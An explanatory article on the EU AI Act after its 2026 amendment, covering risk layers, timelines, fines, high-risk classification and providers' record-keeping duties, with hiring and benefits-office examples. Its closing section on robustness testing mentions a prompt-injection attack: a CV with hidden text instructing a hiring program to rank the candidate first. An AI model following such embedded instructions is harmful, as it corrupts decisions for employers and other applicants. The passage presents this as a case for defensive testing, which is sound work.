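# The EU AI Act: safeguards by risk layer, and decisions that may not be left to AI alone

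## What the Act regulates, whom it binds and when it applies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, prohibits a few, attaches duties to others and leaves most alone. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties make up the bulk of the Act, so much of it does not yet apply.

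### The basic terms, with an example

The Act applies only to software that counts as an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people (recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles). Inference includes both learning from data and reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded, so the Act also covers some old-fashioned expert systems.

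Suppose a supermarket chain receives 4,000 applications for 200 jobs. It buys a program that a software company trained on past hiring files, and the program scores each application. The program is the AI system. The software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and it would still be the provider if it gave the system away. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and in a professional capacity. The applicants are affected persons, a term the Act uses but never defines. The intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, here perhaps "ranking applicants for shop-floor jobs". A simple filter that the chain's own staff wrote to drop everyone under 18 would not be an AI system, because it would involve no inference.

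An organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a chain commissions its own ranking program and uses it under its own name. The provider specifies the system's intended purpose, which largely determines which duties apply.

Article 2 of the consolidated text, reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, extends the Act beyond the Union's borders. It covers foreign providers that sell into the Union, as well as foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used there. A recruiter in London who uses AI to score applicants for a client in Paris is therefore covered. Importers and distributors also have duties, as do manufacturers that build AI into their products.

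The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, or systems developed solely for scientific research. It also does not cover testing before release, except in real-world conditions. People who use AI privately have no deployer duties. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

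### A product safety law that also protects rights

The Act's structure comes from the law on goods such as toys and lifts. Under the EU's common framework for these products, legislators set general requirements and standards bodies write the technical detail. Before sale, the manufacturer must show that the product complies, in some cases through a check by an independent body. The product then receives a CE mark and may be sold in every member state, and national authorities inspect products already on the market. Recital 9 places the high-risk rules inside this framework, so the Act's main legal basis is the EU treaty article on the internal market. Only some rules on police use of AI rest on the article that protects personal data.

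This works well for a lift, because one that carries its rated load in the test will carry it in any building. Discrimination is harder to test for in advance. Whether the supermarket's program puts older applicants at a disadvantage depends on the program, but also on who applies, where the chain sets the cut-off and whether a manager ever opens applications that score below it. The provider sees little of this before the sale.

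Checking early is still worthwhile because bias shows only across thousands of scores, which the provider can examine but a rejected applicant can't. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview uses hiring to illustrate that people often cannot find out why a system produced its output, and so cannot tell whether it treated someone unfairly.

The product approach mostly yields procedural safeguards, which are duties about how people build, check, record or use a system, rather than rules on the result it must reach. An applicant who suspects discrimination will usually have to rely on other law for a remedy. The Act leaves that law intact. Recital 9 preserves existing rights under data protection, consumer and employment law, and recital 10 preserves people's rights against solely automated decisions. The Act departs from the product model in a few respects. It puts duties on deployers, who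 have no real counterpart in the law on toys, and its definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of fundamental rights obligations alongside death and serious damage to property.

Because the Act is product law, it also limits what member states can do on their own, which people concerned with rights may like less. Goods that comply must be free to circulate, and under recital 1 member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. A national parliament that wanted to keep all hiring decisions with people would need an exception. Article 2(11) provides one for employment by permitting national rules that protect workers better against their employers' use of AI. Recital 9 also allows national laws that pursue other legitimate aims, such as the protection of minors.

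### Four risk layers and a separate track for models

The Act has four risk layers. Prohibited practices, such as social scoring, are those the legislators considered unacceptable whatever precautions the user takes. The Commission counts nine such practices. High-risk systems either fall under certain product safety laws (Annex I) or serve a listed sensitive use, such as sorting CVs (Annex III), and they carry by far the most duties. Systems subject to transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, are lawful as long as people learn that they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems carry no specific duties.

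That last layer is probably the largest. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate that it makes up 85% of all AI systems, but the figure dates from the preparation of the original proposal, before chatbots became common, so it would be unwise to rely on it now. Article 4 obliges providers and deployers of all AI systems to support AI literacy among their staff, so the Commission's description of these systems as free of any requirements isn't quite right. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, and nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

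The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the usual example. A model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds the other components, such as a user interface. The four layers apply to the system and depend mostly on how it is used, whereas the model's provider has duties for the model itself, and additional duties if the model is among the most capable. If the software company in the example built its ranking program on another firm's language model, that firm would be responsible for the model and the software company for the program.

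### Ban, reserve or oversee

Law can limit what people leave to a machine by banning the use, reserving the decision to a person, or allowing the machine to decide under human oversight. These are not the Act's own labels, and they do not match its risk layers one to one.

Under a ban, the supermarket chain could not run its ranking program at all, even if a manager read every file and made every decision. If the law reserved the decision for a person, the program could score the applications, but a person would have to make or confirm each rejection before it went out. Under oversight, the program could reject applicants by itself, as long as the chain had assigned somebody able to understand, monitor, override and stop it.

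Reserving a decision to a human differs from requiring human oversight in what happens when the human does nothing. If a machine rejects an applicant and no human acts, the applicant stays in the pool when the law reserves the decision, but the rejection takes effect when the law only requires oversight. People often confuse the two because both involve "a human in the loop".

The Act bans some AI practices (Article 5), requires human oversight of every high-risk system (Article 14), and reserves a few decisions for people. The clearest example of a reserved decision is the rule that two people must verify certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them. Data protection law reserves more decisions than the Act does. Hiring software is high-risk, so the Act requires that a person be able to step in, but it does not by itself require a person to decide who gets a job.

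The categories can also overlap. A manager who confirms two hundred rejections in ten minutes has formally made each decision, but in practice has done less than an attentive overseer would.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on authorities, notified bodies and most penalties |
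| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); start of enforcement for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking duty (Article 50(2)) for content generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
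| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems under the product safety laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by sixteen months and the Annex I duties by a year. In recitals 2 and 40, the European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards providers need to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Starting on time would have raised costs more than the legislators thought justified. They maintained that the amendment does not lower the level of protection. That is fair for most of the high-risk requirements themselves, but someone whom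 a hiring program rejects in early 2027 will not yet benefit from them. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the legislators amend the Act again.

The 2030 date is easy to misread as a general postponement for the public sector. It concerns only systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules begin to apply. For such older systems Article 111(2) has a lenient rule: the high-risk duties reach them only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities get less leniency. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A town that introduces a newly released system for assessing benefit claims in January 2028 has no such grace period and must meet its duties from the start. (The Commission's *Frequently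 Asked Questions* still give 31 December 2030 for public authorities' older systems, but the regulation in the Official Journal prevails. The December date belongs to components of the EU's own large-scale databases.)

For private deployers, the exception depends on when the first unit of a given type and model was placed on the market (recital 39). If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its ranking program in November 2027, it can go on selling the same program in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. The exception's effect will depend on how often providers redesign their products and how strictly authorities interpret "significant". The prohibitions apply to systems of any age.

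### Who enforces the Act, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement for AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The amendment also gave it sole charge of two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or a company in the same corporate group, and the second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions, including systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, which national authorities still supervise. They also still supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group. If a model developer sold the supermarket chain its ranking program directly, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority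 would supervise the chain. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order access to the systems it supervises. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their market access, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

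Staffing has lagged behind these powers. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people as enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The amendment promises the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure. National preparations matter more for high-risk systems, and they were late. Only eight member states had notified their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) from a European Parliament briefing. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

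Article 99, as amended and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets three levels of fines. Violating a prohibition can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the transparency rules and of providers' and deployers' duties. It is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For large companies, the maximum is whichever of the two amounts is higher; for small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion that neglects its duties as a deployer therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a small software firm with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. The amendment extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except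 for violations of the prohibitions. Providers of general-purpose models face a separate fine of up to €15 million or 3%.

These fines do not necessarily apply to public authorities, because each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A benefits office in one country may therefore risk a substantial fine for a breach that would carry no fine in another.

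## How a system is assigned to a risk layer

The provider assigns a system to its risk layer before putting it on the market, mostly on the basis of its intended purpose. No authority does this in advance. If Article 5 bans the use, classification ends there. Otherwise the provider turns to Article 6, under which a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Article 6(1) and Annex I) or because of its use (Article 6(2) and Annex III). Article 6(3) contains four exceptions for systems on the Annex III list. The provider needs to check the transparency duties of Article 50 separately, because they can also apply to high-risk systems.

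These articles leave many borderline cases open. The fullest attempt to settle them is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is unclear when that version will appear. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still describes a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026, and there was no sign of a final text by early December. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports no formal timetable. The draft predates the final wording of the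 2026 amendment, so some of its dates are wrong.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. AI in a lift is usually a component, while software that reads X-rays for signs of cancer can be a medical device in its own right.

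The 2026 amendment changed what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council thought the 2024 definition was unclear and likely to make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified (recital 7). Under the new Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)).

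Suppose a lift has a program that detects people in the doorway and holds the doors open. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. A second program predicts the morning rush and sends empty cabins to the ground floor. Under Article 6(1a), it is not a safety component because it only makes the service faster. But if a fault in it could move a cabin while the doors were open, it would be a safety component under Article 6(1b).

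The amendment therefore narrows the definition less than it might seem, because it keeps the failure test from the 2024 text. A manufacturer still has to work out what happens when the program goes wrong, and can't determine that from the program's stated purpose. The legislators mainly ruled out the argument that AI has a safety function simply because it is part of a regulated product.

They also took some products out of this route. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs an independent check only because of a risk such as radio interference that harms nobody's health (Article 6(1c)). Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, alongside cars and aircraft. AI safety components in Section B products can still be high-risk, but most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Sectoral laws are meant to contain matching requirements instead, and the Commission has to write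 those for machinery in time for August 2028.

### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III covers most of the high-risk systems that make or shape decisions about people. It lists specific uses within eight areas.

| Area | Uses that make a system high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive characteristics; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
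| Education | Deciding on admission; evaluating learning; assessing the right level of education; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people; managing working relationships, for example promotion and dismissal |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring credit; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim or of offending; polygraphs; weighing evidence; profiling in investigations |
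| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; assessing risks posed by travellers; examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges or arbitrators; influencing elections or referendums |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves a listed use. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it by delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation) under conditions set by the Act. An employer's program for assigning desks is therefore not high-risk, even though it deals with employees. The Annex III part of the European Commission's draft gives many examples of what is and isn't covered, and some of the distinctions are fine. A system that follows a man through a station by matching his face against a database is a biometric identification system, but one that follows him by his red scarf is not. An accounting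 firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself and not for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement uses.

Some of the category boundaries are hard to justify by risk. The Commission excludes tax relief from the benefits category because it is not a benefit "as such", even where it supports people financially. A family that depends on €200 a month would presumably be hurt just as much by losing it whether a tax office or a housing office made the error. This is a drawback of using a closed list, but the list also lets providers know when their systems fall outside it.

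A use listed in Annex III can still be unlawful. The annex covers uses in biometrics, law enforcement and migration only to the extent that other EU or national law permits them, and data protection law may forbid a use that the Act only regulates.

### Whether a human reviewer changes the classification

Commentators differ in how they describe the Commission's view on whether a provider can avoid the high-risk layer by having a person approve every output. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) says that human involvement does not "automatically" exclude high-risk status, which could be read to mean that it might do so if the reviewer has enough power to overturn the output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives human involvement a more limited role, saying that it may help to show that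 an exception applies.

The draft supports the narrower reading. The European Commission starts from the system's intended purpose and reasons that a human reviewer changes neither that purpose nor the area of use, and so does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III (paragraph 70). Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid those requirements by meeting one of them.

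Paragraph 71 adds the qualification that, when a provider relies on one of the exceptions in Article 6(3), the type and degree of human involvement can help show what task the system performs. If a caseworker reads the full file and uses AI only to translate a letter, the caseworker's role is evidence that the system's task is minor. If the system recommends a refusal, it has evaluated the case, even if the caseworker may overrule it. The Commission gives a nearly identical example, classifying as high-risk a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. The handler's power to overturn the recommendation does not change the classification, which depends on how much of the assessment the system has already done when the handler sees the case.

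### General-purpose systems

The intended purpose is easy to establish for a program sold to rank job applicants, but much harder for a chatbot that can also write poems and summarise contracts. According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are high-risk simply because users can put them to high-risk uses.

In paragraph 12 of the general part, the European Commission determines a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes about it. If the instructions, terms, contracts and sales material present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material contradicts it. For example,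 a system would still be high-risk if the developer's terms forbid using it for decisions about benefits but the developer's website features a town hall that uses it to approve claims.

This comes close to a presumption that a broadly marketed system is high-risk unless its provider clearly says otherwise. There is good reason for such a rule, since without it a developer could sell to benefits offices without naming benefits as a use and avoid every high-risk duty. But the Court of Justice might not accept the Commission's reading. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses beyond it. The Commission blurs that distinction by inferring intention partly from what is foreseeable.

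If the draft stands, the obvious way for general-purpose providers to avoid high-risk classification is to clearly exclude high-risk uses everywhere. The duties would then fall on customers, because under Article 25(1) an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This could happen to a benefits office that starts assessing claims with an ordinary office chatbot. The 2026 amendment specifies the help that the original provider owes in such a case, including technical documentation and information about known failures. However, the European Parliament and Council kept an exemption for providers who have clearly specified that nobody is to turn their system into a high-risk one. If that exemption applied, the office would have a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them, and in practice it would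 probably have to stop using the chatbot to assess claims.

### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act specifies four situations that meet this condition, and a system needs to fit only one. The provider does not also have to show that the system poses no significant risk. However, the European Commission wants the four situations to be interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They do not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

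A system can qualify for the exception if it performs a *narrow procedural task*, such as turning scans into searchable text, filing documents by type or finding duplicates. In the Commission's visa example, a program qualifies if it sorts attachments into fixed folders labelled "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". It no longer qualifies if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because it is then evaluating the evidence.

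A system may *improve the result of a completed human activity*. For example, a manager writes a promotion report and assigns the rating, and a program then tidies the language. The program must not change the rating or the reasons. A program that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one goes well beyond improvement.

A system may also *detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them*, for example when a teacher's marks suddenly become harsher. This exception brings AI closer to the substance of a decision than the others do, since the system's findings may lead someone to reopen it. The Commission therefore requires that a person has finished the original assessment, that the system only compares it with earlier ones, and that any change gets a proper human review. To make that review possible, the system should flag the discrepancy and give information about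 it.

Finally, a system may do *preparatory work*, such as indexing, searching or linking files, before the assessment begins. The Commission distinguishes between giving general information and evaluating a case. A tool that shows a caseworker the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, unless it also evaluates how they apply to Mrs Novák's claim.

A provider cannot use the exceptions by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission assesses them as one system, even if each would qualify for an exception alone. The same applies to AI agents (systems that carry out linked actions) when they work together on a high-risk task. A component keeps its exception only if it is separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of the case.

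None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health or likely behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any assessment or prediction. The people profiled need not be the people the system affects. For example, the Commission describes a program that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions. The program could fall under the exception for detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

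The profiling rule in Article 6(3) denies the exceptions to many systems. A system that scores individuals for a job, a loan or a benefit almost always uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of them. The supermarket's ranking program does this with every applicant, so neither human review nor a clever description of its task can take it out of the high-risk layer. The exceptions matter mostly for the tools used around such a program.

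### What the provider must record and register

A provider who relies on an exception avoids nearly all the high-risk duties, and so do the deployers who use the system. For instance, nobody has to assign an overseer. The provider's two remaining duties are to document its assessment before the system goes on the market and to register the system in a public EU database. According to the European Commission, the document should state the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the exception and why it applies, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for the document at any time.

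When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they kept the registration requirement, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" (recital 22). To make it simpler and more proportionate, they removed the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available from the entry. The entry still identifies the exception, so a member of the public can learn that a provider considers its tool "preparatory", but the reasons are now in a file that only authorities can demand.

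### What the lighter layers require

Whether Article 50 applies depends on what a system does and hardly at all on the sector where it is used. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt from the marking.

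Deployers must also notify people whom they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and they must disclose deepfakes. They must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Human review can therefore remove a duty here, unlike in Article 6. Further exceptions apply, mainly for criminal investigations.

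The AI literacy duty, which applies in every layer, used to be stricter. The 2024 version of Article 4 obliged providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they have to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy. They should take into account what their staff already know, the context of use and the people the system will be used on. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms (recital 8). A benefits office that runs a short course for its caseworkers would probably comply, even if some of them learned little from it.

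The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model could pose such risk, meaning large-scale harm across the Union, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

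Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Under the code's Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses, a provider decides who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. A benefits office that only uses a product built on the provider's model has none of these duties.

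### Example: four tools in a benefits office

Suppose a town's benefits office buys four AI tools from four unrelated companies. The first scores how likely each claimant is to be eligible for housing benefit, the second sorts incoming documents by type, the third corrects spelling in letters, and the fourth is a website chatbot that explains which forms to use.

| Tool | Classification | What follows |
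| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility score | High-risk (Annex III, public benefits); no exception because it profiles claimants | All high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
| Document sorter | On the Annex III list, but exempt as a narrow procedural task | The provider documents its assessment and registers the system |
| Spelling tool | Not on the Annex III list | No duty specific to the tool |
| Website chatbot | Not high-risk; subject to Article 50 | The provider ensures that users know they are dealing with AI, and that the text it generates carries a machine-readable mark |

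AI literacy applies to all four.

The European Commission considers a system high-risk if a public authority uses it to evaluate eligibility for benefits, even if the system never issues a decision or only leads to benefits being granted. A system that flags suspicious claims for a caseworker is also high-risk, because the flag can delay or stop a payment. Calling an eligibility score a fraud indicator therefore does not change its classification. Banks are treated differently, because Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring.

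The document sorter keeps its exception as long as it only sorts documents or returns incomplete forms to claimants. If it ranked claims by urgency, it would be high-risk, because the order affects who gets help in time. The Commission says a tool that only determines which official should handle a claim is not on the Annex III list, so its provider would not even need to register it.

The spelling tool is not on the list because it is an ordinary office product that is not intended to evaluate claims. If a company sold it specifically for polishing the wording of benefits decisions, the company would be wise to rely on the exception for improving completed human work, and to document and register the tool. That exception would not cover a tool that rewrote the reasons for a refusal, because such a tool would no longer be just improving a finished text.

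Chatbots are the hardest of the four to classify. If the one on the website began to ask claimants about their income and tell them whether they qualified, it would be evaluating eligibility and would very probably be high-risk. The Commission does not discuss this exact case, but it considers a system high-risk if it invites people to medical screenings and checks their eligibility in the process. It treats a chatbot for caseworkers as exempt if it answers factual questions about a claimant, such as the person's age, but as high-risk if it answers legal questions about the claimant's case, because those answers shape the decision.

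A user could easily ask the same chatbot both kinds of question within a minute. A provider who wants the exemption would have to prevent the legal questions or at least exclude them convincingly, which is difficult to do reliably with a modern language model.

The draft is least convincing on summaries. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports. But a summary that omits one diagnosis can change the decision, and the point of buying such a tool is to let caseworkers read less. The exemption depends on caseworkers reading the reports carefully, yet the Act's rules on human oversight don't apply to an exempt tool.

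If one company sold the town all four tools as a package, and the sorter's labels fed into the score, the sorter would become part of a high-risk system and lose its separate exemption.

### The objection that providers classify themselves

The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk and bears the cost if it is, so it is not an ideal judge. The law firm Freshfields describes the exceptions in Article 6(3) as allowing providers to "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. Open-ended terms in the article, such as "preparatory" and "narrow", leave providers room to interpret the exceptions in their own favor.

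Still, there are reasons to let providers classify their own systems. The provider knows the system best. If an authority had to approve every classification, it would have to examine a great many systems that turn out to carry no duties, and many national authorities were themselves set up late. Manufacturers of other goods also make the initial decision about which product laws apply to them. And for systems such as the eligibility score, the provider has little room for self-serving judgement, because Annex III lists the use, the exceptions don't apply to profiling, and the buyer is a public body that can check the list itself.

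Under the Act, market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system they suspect is misclassified and order the provider to bring it into compliance. They can also fine a provider who misclassified a system to circumvent the rules. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up an exempt system in the EU database before they buy it. It is unknown how well these checks will work, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet and there is no record of how often providers misclassify systems or how often authorities notice.

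The weak point is probably the provider who concludes that its system was never on the Annex III list. Such a provider has nothing to register and no assessment to write under Article 6(4), whereas one that relies on an exception at least leaves an entry and a file. With general-purpose tools and the finer distinctions in the draft, that conclusion will often be debatable. A benefits office that searches the database for a product and finds no entry cannot tell whether the provider considered Annex III and ruled it out or never looked at it.

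## Risk management, documentation and logs: the provider's record

Once a provider classifies its system as high-risk, it must keep a record of that system from the first design decisions until well after the sale. Suppose the software company trained the supermarket's ranking program on files from retailers whose managers seldom hired anyone over 55, and that in tests, applicants over 55 score on average eight points out of 100 below younger applicants with the same experience. From December 2027, when the duties for hiring systems begin to apply, the company will have to address that gap in nearly every document it writes about the program.

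| Duty | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Foreseeable risks, test results, experience from use | Measures against each risk and a judgement on what remains | The provider's staff; authorities, through the technical documentation |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Training, validation and test data | Findings on origin, gaps and bias | The same |
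| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Tests under normal and hostile conditions | Declared levels of accuracy | Deployers and authorities |
| Logs (Article 12) | Events while the system runs | An automatic record | Deployers, the provider and authorities |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The results of all the work above | One file in nine parts | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | What a user needs from that file | A manual | Deployers |
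| Quality management (Article 17) | The provider's working methods | Written policies and procedures | The provider's staff, authorities and notified bodies |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Data from deployers and other sources | Findings that feed back into risk management | The provider; authorities on request |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | A serious incident | A report and an investigation | Market surveillance authorities |

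Applicants, who do not appear in the last column, receive none of these documents. They will have to get most of their information about the program from the supermarket chain.

### Finding the risk and judging what is left of it

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes risk management as a continuous process that the provider repeats throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It estimates how serious they are, including under foreseeable misuse, such as when a chain uses scores for shop-floor jobs to pick its managers. Data from systems already in use may reveal further risks.

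The provider must then take measures in a fixed order of preference: remove or reduce each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, control what it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The company would enter the age gap as a risk of discrimination. It might discover that the program uses the year of graduation as a stand-in for age, drop that field and retrain on a better-balanced set of files, reducing the gap to two points. As a control, it could add a warning for when very few older applicants reach the shortlist. Somebody must then judge whether the remaining gap is acceptable, and Article 9 gives no figure. It does require the provider to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so the company can't wait for the result before deciding that two points is acceptable. But the company chooses the threshold, and unless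 a harmonised standard supplies a stricter one, there may be little to stop it from choosing a lenient one.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a store manager discards every older applicant on the shortlist, that is a matter for the chain and for employment law.

### Checking the data

The gap began in the training data, so the data checks are probably the company's best chance of catching it early. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what is missing. If a system does not learn from data, these rules apply only to its test data.

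The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. The company assumed that the people managers hired in the past were the suitable ones. Once stated, this assumption is clearly doubtful, because the files also reflect the managers' preferences.

Article 10 then requires the provider to examine the data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. If the chain hires the people who score well and the next version of the program is trained on data about those hires, the gap can grow with each version. The data must also suit the place where the program is used, so files from German discount stores may be a poor basis for ranking applicants in Portugal.

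To test for bias, the company needs to know which applicants belong to which group. Age is subject to ordinary data protection rules, but health, ethnic origin and religion are "special categories" of personal data, which data protection law generally forbids processing without a specific ground. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council inserted in 2026, provides a ground for detecting and correcting bias. The company could use it to check whether the program marks down applicants with disabilities, if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, prevent other parties from accessing the data, delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them.

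Before the amendment, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. It now extends to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but the extension creates no duty to look for bias. The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare for 2027. Permission to process data is of little use if nobody collected the data, and many hiring files contain nothing about disability or ethnic origin.

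### Accuracy, robustness and attacks

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but again does not specify the figures. An overall accuracy figure can hide the age problem. If one applicant in ten is over 55, a program that judges 93% of the younger applicants correctly and only 67% of the older ones is still right for about 90% of all applicants.

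*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into concrete controls on how an organisation works and tests of how a system behaves. The tests for Article 15 include feeding the system extreme cases, attacking it, and checking whether its confidence matches its performance. An attack on a hiring program could be as simple as a CV with hidden text instructing the program to rank the candidate first. The tests also include drift detection, which means watching for changes in the incoming data. The program might need this if the chain opened stores in a town where many people are retired.

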